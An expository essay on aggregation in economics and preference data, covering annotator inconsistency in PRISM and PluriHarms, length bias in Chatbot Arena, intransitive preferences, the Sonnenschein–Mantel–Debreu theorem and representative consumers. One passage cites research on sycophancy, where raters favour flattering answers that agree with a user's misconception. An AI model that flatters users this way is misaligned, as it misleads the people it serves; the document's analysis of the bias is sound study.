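Survey respondents answer separately, but people in markets also react to each other, which can change the effect of a mistake. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, start from the objection that many known departures from rationality are systematic and so can't cancel. In one of their examples, which involves no interaction, donations to a large Dutch charity rose by about 11 per cent when the Netherlands adopted the euro. A euro was worth 2.20 guilders, so donors who rounded this to two would have given 10 per cent more without meaning to. They had all rounded in the same direction, so the error appeared almost unchanged in the total.

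When people interact, it matters whether they want to do the same as others or the opposite. Actions are strategic complements if one person doing more gives others a reason to do more too, as when shops raise their prices because their rivals have. They are strategic substitutes if it gives others a reason to do less, as when a firm cuts its output because a competitor has increased its own.

Suppose a fifth of sellers mistakenly charge $10 too much. If the other sellers ignore them, the average price is $2 too high. If the others add 90 cents to their own prices for every dollar by which the average price is too high, the average ends up about $7.14 too high. If they take off 90 cents instead, the average is only about $1.16 too high. The proportion of irrational sellers and the size of their mistake are the same in all three cases.

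Fehr and Tyran demonstrated the first effect in an experiment where groups of four people set prices between 1 and 30. Each player's best price was higher when the others' prices were higher. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two-thirds, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6 but left real earnings at equilibrium unchanged. Some groups saw their possible earnings in real terms, and others saw them in nominal terms, not corrected for the price level. The best response was equally easy to find in both versions, but groups with real figures adjusted fairly quickly and groups with nominal figures took much longer. Few individuals were badly confused by the nominal figures, but a player who expects others to keep their prices up does best by keeping her own up too.

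A later experiment, reported in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2008), compared the two kinds of setting. Prices adjusted extremely quickly when actions were substitutes and very slowly when they were complements. Players' expectations were more rational under substitutes. The 2005 paper suggests why mistakes might become rarer under substitutes. When sensible players move away from a mistaken one, that player loses more and has a stronger reason to correct the mistake.

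When annotators never see each other's votes, nothing dampens or magnifies their errors before pooling. That changes if their pay or continued employment depends on agreeing with other annotators. An annotator who thinks the shorter answer is better but expects the others to prefer the longer one then has a reason to vote for the longer one. This makes votes strategic complements and makes agreement between annotators a worse sign of accuracy.

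### How consistent annotators are

The simplest test of whether an annotator has an opinion is to ask the same question twice. Few datasets allow this, because people rarely rate the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts for how harmful they were. The researchers used a program to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more.

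By this measure, 20 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The paper reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by nearly 60 on average. But 44 of those remaining pairs repeat the same prompt and reply exactly, and they differ by 35 on average. The true rate of inconsistency in PRISM could be well above 20 per cent.

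The PluriHarms rate has a different weakness. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a careful annotator should have scored the two differently. The other three pairs differ only in wording, so they give a cleaner measure. On these, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of the 281 observations and by more than 30 in 17 per cent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

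Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 exact repeats in PRISM. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes. One annotator, for example, scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classed another 14 as preferences that people construct on the spot, as when an annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Four looked like misreadings, and one like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

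The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases illustrate inconsistency but don't show how common it is. The labels also depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could care about a given reply. PRISM participants scored replies from several models side by side, so a plain greeting might get 100 next to worse replies and 10 next to a warmer one. That difference would still mislead anyone who reads the score as a fixed value, but it would not mean that the annotator had no preference. Scores can also drift without changing the order, since someone who scores 20 points higher on Fridays may still pick the same answer from any pair.

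Removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the average harm ratings, which would have stayed about the same if those annotators were only adding noise. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness.

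Part of this may be arithmetic, because a harsh annotator who scores almost everything above 90 has little room to contradict herself. Even so, the choice of whom to include affects the answer, so the errors are not cancelling around a shared centre. That doesn't mean the consistent annotators are right or that a developer should keep only them, and the paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Screening annotators by background wouldn't help, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

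Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons rest on stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. They also point out that a repeat test can't detect when people understand the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each could be perfectly consistent, but the average of their votes would measure neither quality.

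Disagreement also does not prove that someone has made a mistake. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to 107 questions on which Malaysians often differ. For example, 1957 and 1963 are both defensible answers to when Malaysia became independent, since the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Each question had three answers, and three people accepted or rejected each one. At least two answers won majority approval on 79 per cent of the questions. If annotators had to choose between two acceptable answers, their votes could split even if none of them had made an error.

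That 79 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the questions would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The case that people saw merit in several answers therefore depends on the written reasons they gave. Becker found a similar difficulty with demand curves, where chance would also produce a pattern that looks like judgment.

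### Length and flattery

Unlike random errors, which can hide a preference, errors that people share can create a false one in the pooled data. The length of an answer is a well-documented possible source of such errors. In August 2024 the organisers of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots, added the length and formatting of the answers to their Bradley–Terry model. Length predicted the votes much more strongly than headings, lists or bold type did, and several chatbots moved up or down the rankings once the organisers adjusted for these features.

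Voters may have been right to favour longer answers, since these often contain more useful information. A statistical adjustment for length can't separate the value of that information from a bias towards length itself. To do that, researchers need pairs in which they already know which answer is better, as in the example where the short answer lost with 44 per cent of the vote.

Flattery is easier to recognise as a bias when the flattering answer is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Whether an answer matched the user's own views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In a separate test, people sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a user's misconception over a correct one. An annotator who does this may do it consistently, and would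 then pass any test that repeats the same comparisons. If most annotators share the bias, hiring more of them does not reduce it.

Grandmont's crowds, described earlier, behaved regularly as a whole because people's reactions varied widely. But people tend to react to length and flattery in the same way, which makes these dangerous because the resulting errors are less likely to cancel out.

### Do individuals really have cyclic preferences?

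An annotator who changes her mind from day to day is unreliable, but her preferences need not form a cycle. Cycles within one person would be a deeper kind of incoherence, and the best-known evidence for them comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He offered people pairs of simple gambles from a series in which the prize fell in small steps as the chance of winning rose. The chances looked almost the same for neighbouring gambles, and some people chose the one with the bigger prize. The difference in chances was obvious between the two ends of the series, and there the same people chose the safer gamble, so their choices formed a cycle.

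People sometimes choose differently when they face the same pair again, so Tversky defined a cycle by how often a person made each choice. A person's choices formed a cycle if they chose a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time, but chose a over c less than half the time. Several of his participants showed this pattern.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), argue that failing Tversky's test does not show that a person has cyclic preferences. Ana, Ben and Cleo's three rankings of pizza, curry and soup produced a circle of two-to-one majorities. A single diner could produce the same circle if she woke up with Ana's ranking on a third of days, Ben's on a third and Cleo's on a third. She would choose pizza over curry, curry over soup, and soup over pizza, each two-thirds of the time. She would fail the test even though her ranking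 on any given day is coherent.

A different test allows for this. Write P(a, b) for how often the person chooses a over b, and add up

P(a, b) + P(b, c) + P(c, a)

A person with a fixed ranking agrees with either one or two of these three choices, so the sum is 1 or 2. Someone who switches between rankings must therefore have a sum from 1 to 2, and the diner's is exactly 2. A person who always chose in a circle would have a sum of 3 or 0. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the results were consistent with coherent rankings that change from time to time.

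Replications have also weakened Tversky's case. Ranyard and Taylor note in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported him but later research cast doubt on the evidence. *Risky decision making* lists several recent attempts that did not reproduce his pattern.

But the newer test is easy to pass. A person who has cyclic preferences but follows them only 60 per cent of the time has a sum of 1.8, which is within the permitted range. So there is only weak evidence either that individuals have cyclic preferences or that they never do.

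If Tversky was right that people follow a common rule of ignoring small differences, then their preference cycles all run in the same direction and will survive pooling, just as a shared taste for long answers does. If people only switch between coherent rankings, pooling treats one person on three different days like three different people. Coherent rankings can still produce a cycle when pooled, as the diner's choices show.

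## How consistent individuals can produce an inconsistent total

Like votes, the purchases of consistent individuals can add up to an inconsistent total. Dora and Emil each have $6 a day to spend on rice and beans. On Monday rice costs $2 a kilo and beans cost $1 a kilo. On Tuesday the prices are swapped.

| | Bought on Monday | Bought on Tuesday | Monday's basket at Tuesday's prices | Tuesday's basket at Monday's prices |
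|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 3 kg rice | 2.2 kg rice, 1.9 kg beans | $3.00 | $6.30 |
| Emil | 1.8 kg rice, 2.4 kg beans | 3 kg beans | $6.60 | $3.00 |
| Both | 4.8 kg rice, 2.4 kg beans | 2.2 kg rice, 4.9 kg beans | $9.60 | $9.30 |

Dora obeys the weak axiom. On Tuesday she could have bought her Monday basket for $3 and chose something else, but on Monday her Tuesday basket would have cost $6.30, 30 cents more than she had. Emil obeys it too, because he could have afforded his Tuesday basket on Monday but not his Monday basket on Tuesday.

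Together they have $12, and each day's total would have cost less than $10 on the other day, so a single shopper who made these purchases would have broken the axiom. The pair also buy more of each food, rice and beans, when it costs $2 than when it costs $1.

### Why the total goes wrong

Cheaper rice makes Dora richer, because she had been spending all her money on it. To set this effect aside, as Becker did for his shoppers, suppose she had only $3 on Tuesday, just enough for the three kilos of rice she bought on Monday. She could have afforded anything else that $3 would buy on Tuesday when she chose the rice on Monday, so to be consistent she must choose the rice again. The whole change in her purchases therefore comes from the other $3. With it, she buys 1.9 kilos of beans and 0.8 kilos less rice.

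Rice is an inferior good for Dora, which is economists' term for a good that a person buys less of as she gets richer. Beans are an inferior good for Emil. When beans are cheap, he has $3 to spare, so he buys 1.8 kilos of rice and cuts his beans from 3 kilos to 2.4.

The weak axiom allows this behaviour because it requires only that at least one of the last two figures in a shopper's row is more than $6. Dora meets the requirement with one figure and Emil with the other, so when we add their rows, neither total is more than $12.

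The problem would not have arisen if Dora and Emil had each obeyed a stricter rule, the law of demand. Quah's *The Aggregate Weak Axiom in a Financial Economy through Dominant Substitution Effects* uses a version that compares purchases at any two sets of prices with income held fixed. Here it requires the two figures in each row to add up to more than $12. If both rows met this requirement, the pair's figures would add up to more than $24, so they could not both be $12 or less. The law of demand therefore carries over from individuals to the total, while the weak axiom generally does not. But a consistent person can still violate the law of demand, as Dora and Emil do with figures that add up to $9.30 and $9.60.

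### The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem

In the early 1970s economists asked how irregular the total could become. They mostly studied economies in which people own and trade goods, so a person's income is the value of what she owns. Her excess demand is what she wants to consume minus what she has. If she owns ten loaves and wants to consume six loaves and four fish, her excess demand is minus four loaves and plus four fish. Aggregate excess demand is the sum over everyone, and the market is in equilibrium when prices make this sum zero for every good.

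Three properties carry over from individuals to the aggregate under ordinary conditions:

- It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes it jump.
- It obeys Walras's law, named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. The value of everything people want to buy equals the value of everything they want to sell, because each person spends exactly what her sales bring in.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

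The theorem shows that nothing else carries over to the total. Gérard Debreu's 1974 version, as Kirman states it, applies to any function with these three properties and any minimum price, however small. Some group of consumers with well-behaved preferences, each owning some of every good, has an aggregate excess demand equal to that function at all prices above the minimum. "Well-behaved" means that they always want more and prefer a mixture of two baskets they like equally to either one alone. The group need not have more consumers than there are goods.

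With two goods, we can see why by building such a market. A baker sells ten loaves for fish whatever the price. A fisher, who is the only buyer, wants these amounts:

| Price of a loaf, in fish | Loaves the fisher wants | Shortage or surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 short |
| 2 | 8 | 2 over |
| 3 | 12 | 2 short |
| 4 | 8 | 2 over |

The fisher's purchases look erratic, but they can't break the weak axiom. Whenever bread gets cheaper, he can afford his old purchase with fish left over, and he could not have afforded his new one at the old price. This is true however many loaves he buys, as long as he always buys bread. The same reasoning applies to the baker, who always sells it.

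Their total does break the axiom. At two fish per loaf, the pair together want to sell two loaves for four fish, but at three fish per loaf they want to buy two loaves for six. A single trader who behaved like this would be buying bread when it was expensive and selling it when it was cheap, even though they could afford either trade at both prices.

The same method produces any continuous curve of shortages and surpluses. The baker sells the same large number of loaves at every price, and the fisher buys that number plus the shortage, or minus the surplus, that the curve shows at that price. This works if the baker's number is larger than the biggest surplus on the curve. Once we exclude prices near zero, the surplus cannot grow without limit, so such a number always exists.

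For more goods, Chiappori and Ekeland, in *Individual Excess Demands*, give a short proof along similar lines. If V(p) is how well off a person is at prices p, her excess demand is

z(p) = −∇V(p) / λ(p)

∇V(p) lists how quickly her well-being changes as each price rises. A rise in the price of something she buys hurts her in proportion to how much she buys, so V determines the direction of her trade, meaning the proportions in which she gives up some goods for others. The size of the trade depends on λ, which can be almost any smooth positive function that halves when all prices double. Her trades at all possible prices cover only a thin surface in the space of conceivable trades, which leaves enough freedom to find preferences that fit.

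With three goods, the trades whose value is zero at given prices lie in a plane. Choose three people whose trades point in directions spaced evenly around the plane. Any trade in the plane is then a combination of positive amounts in those three directions, so choosing the right sizes at each set of prices produces any total we want. With n goods, this takes n people. Polemarchakis and Geanakoplos (1980) studied smaller groups in *On the Disaggregation of Excess Demand Functions* and showed that m people can match a prescribed total at a given set of prices, along with its response to price changes in m independent directions. The total for a few people trading many goods is therefore still somewhat restricted, but an economy of millions has more than enough people to avoid this restriction unless it trades millions of goods.

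Hugo Sonnenschein began this work with *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972), which showed that over some range of prices the excess demand for one good could follow any polynomial. In 1973 he asked whether continuity and Walras's law were the only restrictions on market excess demand, and Rolf Mantel and Debreu each published a proof in 1974 that they were. According to *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012), the question came from older research on when a demand function can be derived from a utility function. Economists considered that research successful for individual demand, but took the answer for markets as bad news.

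It was bad news because economists wanted each economy to have one equilibrium that prices would settle at. The market for bread has at least three, one somewhere between each pair of neighbouring prices in the table. The one between two and three fish is unstable. If the price rises slightly above it, bread runs short and the price rises further, and if the price falls slightly below it, unsold loaves push the price down further. Kirman argues that macroeconomists turned to the representative consumer because they could not derive a unique and stable equilibrium from assumptions about individuals. Assuming that the whole economy behaves like one person guarantees such an equilibrium.

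### Making the consumers more alike

Dora and Emil's inconsistent total depended on inferior goods. But consistent individuals can produce an inconsistent total even if their preferences are homothetic, which means that a person who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. Mantel (1976) proved this in *Homothetic preferences and community excess demand functions*.

The total can be inconsistent because a change in prices redistributes income between people with different tastes. Suppose a baker owns ten loaves and eats two loaves with every fish, while a fisher owns ten fish and eats two fish with every loaf. If a loaf costs half a fish, the baker eats five loaves and the fisher four. If it costs two fish, the baker is much richer and eats eight, while the fisher eats two and a half. Total bread consumption therefore rises from 9 loaves to 10.5 when the price of bread quadruples.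 If each had started with five loaves and five fish, the total would have fallen from 10.5 to 9.75.

Kirman and Koch (1986) removed both of these differences in *Market Excess Demand in Exchange Economies with Identical Preferences and Collinear Endowments*. In their economy, everyone has the same preferences and owns goods in the same proportions, though some people own more than others. A price change therefore cannot make one person richer relative to another. Kirman and Koch found that almost any aggregate excess demand is still possible, provided there are enough people and they are not all equally rich. The shared preferences are not homothetic, so rich and poor people divide their spending among goods differently.

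A group behaves like one person in the special case mentioned earlier, where everyone's preferences are homothetic and identical. *An Extension of Mantel (1976) to Incomplete Markets* (Hens, 2001) explains that homothetic preferences are also enough when tastes differ, if everyone owns the same mix of goods. Nearly identical preferences are not enough, because *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences* (Gjerstad, 1996) shows that such an economy can still have several equilibria.

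The theorem doesn't strictly cover Dora and Emil, who have fixed incomes in dollars and own no rice or beans. Their case concerns market demand, which is much harder to analyse because each person has to spend exactly her income, so we can no longer choose the size of her purchases at each price. The question stayed open for more than twenty years, until Chiappori and Ekeland (1996) showed in *Exterior Differential Calculus and Aggregation Theory* that any demand function that obeys Walras's law can be the sum of n consistent consumers' demands, where n is the number of goods. The result holds only near a given set of prices and only for analytic functions, a stronger requirement than smoothness. Their later paper left open whether it extends to all prices at once, or to functions that are merely smooth.

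### What the theorem leaves standing

Economists nicknamed this the "anything goes" theorem, which is an exaggeration because equilibria still exist. If bread is almost free, people want more of it than there is, and if it is expensive enough, they want less. Excess demand varies continuously with price, so it must be zero at some price in between. A similar argument works for any number of goods. Every such equilibrium is also efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain from a reallocation unless someone else loses.

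The argument uses what happens at prices near zero, and the theorem excludes those prices. Yves Balasko objected in 1986 that we know something about excess demand near zero prices, so far fewer functions are possible than the theorem suggests. Kirman replies that this does not materially affect his point. He is right for his purposes, since the three equilibria in the bread market are all at ordinary prices.

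More detailed records also bring back restrictions on what consistent consumers can produce. In *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, Brown and Matzkin (1996) showed that records of prices, each person's income and the total quantity of each good can be incompatible with consistent consumers, even when the records don't show who bought what. Suppose a town has ten loaves at $2 each and two fish at $1 each on one day, and two loaves at $1 each and ten fish at $2 each on another. Greta has $10 to spend on each day, and Hugo has $12.

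On the first day Greta bought at most two fish, because there were only two. She must have spent the rest of her money on bread, and any such basket would have cost her at most $8 on the second day. Likewise, her second basket would have cost at most $8 on the first day. So she broke the weak axiom whatever she bought. But we can conclude this only if we know the incomes. Without them, we could suppose that Greta had nearly all the money on one day and Hugo had nearly all of it on the other, and then both could have been consistent.

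Brown (1996), in *Three Lectures on The Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, reports that these records can refute the claim that consumers maximise utility, but not the claim that the observed equilibria are locally unique and stable. So although the theorem allows wildly unstable markets, no finite set of such observations could prove that one exists.

The theorem also doesn't show how often the irregular cases occur. It lets us choose consumers to fit the total we want, and some of the choices are strange. In Mantel's homothetic version, as Hens presents it, the consumers may have to own so much that the irregular total is small compared with their possessions. Hildenbrand and Grandmont, by contrast, got regular totals from populations in which incomes or reactions to prices are suitably spread out.

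Quah describes another way to get a regular total. If everyone obeys the law of demand and owns the same mix of goods, aggregate excess demand satisfies the weak axiom. People who trade claims on future income obey the law of demand if each person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike gambling with a given fraction of their wealth, varies by less than four across all levels of wealth. If people own different mixes, Quah needs stricter conditions on risk aversion, and the guarantee holds only near an equilibrium. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a particular market is irregular, but anyone who treats its total as one person's choices needs some evidence about the people in it.

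### Cycles in votes

Ana, Ben and Cleo's votes fail for much the same reason as Dora and Emil's purchases. A majority prefers pizza to curry, a majority prefers curry to soup, and a majority prefers soup to pizza. Each friend disagrees with a different one of these majorities. That disagreement keeps the friend's own ranking from going in a circle, but the other two friends outvote it.

A Condorcet cycle lets whoever arranges the votes choose the winner, because the dish left out of the first vote wins the second. If the friends first choose between pizza and curry, pizza wins and then loses to soup. If they start with curry and soup, curry wins and then loses to pizza.

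We can picture the cycle with a cube whose three axes show the share of votes for pizza over curry, for curry over soup and for soup over pizza. A single voter is at a corner, since each of her shares is 0 or 1. Six of the eight corners are rankings, and the other two, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), are cycles. Ana is at (1, 1, 0), Ben at (0, 1, 1) and Cleo at (1, 0, 1). Their average is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which is closest to the cycle at (1, 1, 1), even though none of the three voters is at that corner.

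Dora and Emil's figures also show that a point midway between two permitted points can be forbidden. The weak axiom rules out only rows in which both of the last two figures are $6 or less. It allows Dora's $3.00 and $6.30 and Emil's $6.60 and $3.00, but it rules out their averages, $4.80 and $4.65. This can't happen under the law of demand, because if two rows each add up to more than $12, so does their average.

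The mathematician Donald Saari has long argued that such failures are a general feature of aggregation. *The Source of Some Paradoxes from Social Choice and Probability* (Saari, 1986) uses a single geometric argument to explain both inconsistent election results and Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every part of a population reverses in the whole.

Simpson's paradox affected 70 Californian schools in the first year of a scheme that rewarded improvement, according to Saari's *"Mathematical Social Sciences;" An Oxymoron?*. He illustrates the paradox with coloured balls in urns, but the same numbers can describe a school. In one group of pupils, the pass rate rises from 33 per cent (200 out of 600) to 37.5 per cent (900 out of 2,400). In the other, it rises from 46 per cent (1,100 out of 2,400) to 50 per cent (300 out of 600). But the overall pass rate falls from 43 to 40 per cent,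 because the weaker group has grown and the stronger one has shrunk.

Saari (1990), in *The Aggregate Excess Demand Function and Other Aggregation Procedures*, compares markets and votes directly. He extended the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem from the full set of goods to every smaller set of two or more, so with three goods it also covers each of the three pairs. We can therefore infer nothing from the aggregate excess demand when people trade all three goods about what it would be if they could trade only two of them. He proved a similar theorem for elections decided on different sets of issues.

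One of Saari's examples shows how a group's ranking can change when an option disappears, even without a Condorcet cycle. Fifteen committee members must choose one drink for a party. Six rank milk first, then wine, then beer. Five rank beer, wine, milk, and four rank wine, beer, milk. If they each vote for their favourite, milk comes first with six votes and wine comes last with four. If the shop then runs out of beer and they vote again, wine beats milk by nine votes to six, although nobody's preferences have changed.

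Each member ranked milk and wine the same way after beer became unavailable. The group's ranking reversed because the first vote counted only favourites, so members who preferred beer had no say between milk and wine until beer was removed. Counting votes on each pair separately avoids this problem, but it ignores which answers came from the same voter. The pizza, curry and soup votes could equally have come from two people whose preferences cycle in one direction and a third whose preferences cycle in the other.

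Saari concludes that we should expect "anything can happen" from procedures that respond to changes in people's preferences. This is well supported as a claim about what is possible, but it does not imply that most groups are inconsistent. If three voters each rank three dishes at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or about 6 per cent. With very many such voters, the figure is close to 9 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of dishes grows.

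Real opinions follow patterns, and some patterns rule out cycles altogether. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle if they all place the options along the same line, such as from mild to spicy, and each likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The voters can still disagree about which option is best. Annotators who compare chatbot answers on accuracy, length and tone at once may not share such a line.

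## When the representative consumer disagrees with everyone represented

Dora and Emil's total is inconsistent, but under some conditions a group buys exactly what one consumer would buy at any prices. Even then, that consumer's preferences may differ from those of the group's members.

### When a group buys like one person

William Gorman's 1953 condition concerns how people spend an extra dollar. Suppose that at today's prices Kay buys two loaves a week plus one for every $10 of her income, and Leo buys five loaves plus one for every $10 of his. If Leo gives Kay $10, she buys one more loaf and he buys one fewer. Together they buy seven loaves plus one for every $10 of their joint income, however they divide the money. But if Leo bought three loaves with every extra $10, the same gift would reduce the total by two loaves, and we could no longer predict the total from their joint income alone.

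Gorman proved that total demand depends only on prices and total income, not on how that income is distributed, if and only if everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Preference and Aggregation*, state this condition in terms of Engel curves, which show how much of a good a person buys at each income. The curves must be straight lines with the same slope for everyone. When this condition holds, the representative consumer is also a sound guide to the group's welfare. But it requires a millionaire and a pensioner to divide their next dollar identically between bread, holidays and everything else. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, calls communities like this "extremely implausible".

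Paul Samuelson proved in *Social Indifference Curves* (1956) that a community does not in general have preferences of its own over total quantities of goods. In his parable, however, a family can have them if it agrees on how to weigh its members' interests and redistributes its income accordingly whenever prices change. We can give each total basket the value of the best way to divide it among the members. The family then always buys the most valuable basket it can afford, as a single consumer would. Dora and Emil's total broke the weak axiom because each had $6 whatever the prices were. If they had shared their $12 as Samuelson's family does, their total could not have broken it.

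Varian (1981), in *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand*, gives a short proof of Samuelson's result and asks how well it describes a country. Governments do try to redistribute with some consistency when relative prices change, so he thinks the assumption may not be totally unrealistic. But they use taxes, subsidies and rationing more than direct transfers of money. He extends the result to these tools, provided the welfare they can produce from each total basket meets a mathematical condition. He is more doubtful about relying on homothetic preferences and proportional ownership. Under those conditions, a country would spend the same share of its income on food as it grew richer at constant prices. This prediction typically doesn't fit the data.

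Cherchye and colleagues distinguish a "positive" representative consumer, who only has to buy what the group buys, from a "normative" one, whose preferences must also measure the group's welfare. Testing for a positive representative is easy because we only have to check that the group's total purchases contain no revealed preference cycle. Jerison notes that national totals recorded over time rarely contain one. To find a normative representative, researchers also need each person's purchases. Cherchye and colleagues' most general test can confirm that a normative representative exists but can never rule one out, because there are always more candidates to try.

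Gorman didn't trust the positive representative consumer. In 1976 he wrote that this consumer was "as likely as not to be radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable".

### Averaging people's utilities

Many economic models treat one person's utility function as the average utility of the population, without adding up purchases. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask when this is legitimate if the representative must have the same type of utility function as everyone else.

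Suppose two people each get utility √x from spending x dollars. If they have $50 each, their average utility is about 7.1. If one has $100 and the other has nothing, it is 5. The average amount of money is $50 in both cases, so a representative consumer whose utility depends only on that average can't match the average utility in both. This happens even though the two people have identical tastes, because an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has little. Jackson and Yariv prove that when people consume separately, such a representative exists only if an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, however much they already have.

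The conditions are looser when everyone shares the same outcome, as with a public park, but most standard models still fail them. Suppose two people will share a sum of money. One values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the other at 50 cents, and each applies the same discount to every further year. Given a choice between $100 at some date and $130 a year later, the patient person always prefers to wait and the impatient one never does. On average they value next year's dollar at 70 cents, so $130 in a year is worth $91 to them, less than $100 now. But if the choice is between $100 in ten years and $130 in eleven, waiting has the higher average value, because the impatient person values both sums so little that the patient person's preference decides the result. When the tenth year arrives, taking the $100 will have the higher average value. The choice based on their average therefore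 reverses over time, even though neither person's preference changes. Jackson and Yariv showed in earlier work that this happens whenever we average people who discount the future at different constant rates.

Their result is less sweeping than the paper's title suggests, because it doesn't rule out every kind of representative consumer. Two people with identical Cobb–Douglas tastes fail the test for separate consumption, yet together they buy exactly what one consumer with those tastes would buy. When consumption is shared, the average of people's utilities is still a utility function, though of a different type from theirs. The result is a serious problem for a modeller who gives the representative consumer a constant discount rate and claims that it stands for a population whose rates differ.

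### Kirman's four criticisms

Kirman makes four criticisms of the representative consumer, granting more to his opponents as he goes. The first is that there is no good reason to expect a group of rational people to act like one rational person. His main evidence for this is the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem.

He then assumes that a representative consumer does fit the group, and asks what happens when a government changes its policy. Suppose a young household and an old household each have an income of $1,000 a month. The young one spends three-quarters of its income on rent and the old one spends a quarter. Together they spend $1,000 on rent, as would a single consumer with $2,000 who always spends half her income on rent. Now the government taxes the old household $400 and gives the money to the young one. The young household spends $1,050 on rent and the old one $150, for a total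 of $1,200. The single consumer's income is still $2,000, so she would still spend $1,000. A different consumer, who spends 60 per cent of her income on rent, would fit the new total, but nobody could have identified her from the data from before the tax alone.

Kirman cites two published examples of this problem. John Geweke constructed one in which using a representative consumer leads to the wrong conclusion about the effect of production subsidies. Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe studied margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares and which some people hoped would make share prices less volatile. These limits change the behaviour of only some investors, so a representative investor who matched the whole market before the rule took effect no longer matches it afterwards. That makes the representative a poor basis for predicting the rule's effects.

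Kirman next supposes that the representative makes the same choices as the group both before and after the change. Even then, we can't reliably judge whether the change was good by asking which situation the representative prefers, because the representative may prefer situation A to situation B when every person represented prefers B to A. This is called Pareto inconsistency.

Kirman illustrates this with a diagram of two people and two goods. In the first situation both people face the same budget line, and in the second they both face another line that crosses it. Each person's indifference curves, which join baskets that the person likes equally, show that both people prefer what they choose in the second situation. Because there are two people, their total purchases lie on budget lines twice as far from the origin. Kirman draws a representative consumer's indifference curves so that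 they touch these outer lines at the two totals. The representative therefore buys what the pair buys in both situations. But the first total lies on a higher curve than the second, so the representative prefers the first situation.

We can reproduce this with numbers. Olga and Pavel have $12 each in both situations.

| | First situation: loaves $1, fish $2 | Second situation: loaves $2, fish $1 |
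|---|---|---|
| Olga | 8 loaves, 2 fish | 2 loaves, 8 fish |
| Pavel | 6 loaves, 3 fish | 3 loaves, 6 fish |
| Both | 14 loaves, 5 fish | 5 loaves, 14 fish |

Olga's baskets would each have cost her $18 in the other situation, and Pavel's would each have cost him $15. Their purchases therefore don't reveal which situation they prefer. Suppose they both like fish enough to prefer the second. Their joint purchases don't reveal this either, because each total would have cost $33 in the other situation and they have $24 between them. A representative consumer could therefore make both joint purchases but prefer the first situation.

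Kirman's last criticism is that economists who test a theory of individual behaviour on a representative consumer are also testing the assumption that the economy behaves like one person. If the test fails, they can't tell whether the theory or the assumption is wrong. For example, one theory holds that people base their spending on the income they expect in the long run. American consumption responds less to changes in current income than the theory predicts for a single consumer. Some economists responded by assuming that this consumer interprets a pay rise in increasingly complicated ways. Richard Clarida instead modelled a population in which everyone follows the theory and saves for retirement, and people differ only in age. Their total spending was as smooth as in the real data.

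### How large the disagreement can be

Kirman concluded that the representative "deserves a decent burial". Jerison thinks economists shouldn't abandon representative consumers just because they can be Pareto inconsistent, since the inconsistency might be small or might arise only when the people represented are unrealistic.

He points out that the representative in Kirman's diagram matches the group only at the two budgets being compared. Olga and Pavel's representative has the same weakness. We could choose which situation she preferred because two purchases reveal so little. Jerison requires the representative to match the group at all prices and total incomes, given some rule for how people's incomes depend on these. We can then no longer choose her preference because, as Varian shows, two smooth utility functions that lead to the same purchases at all prices and incomes rank all baskets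 in the same order.

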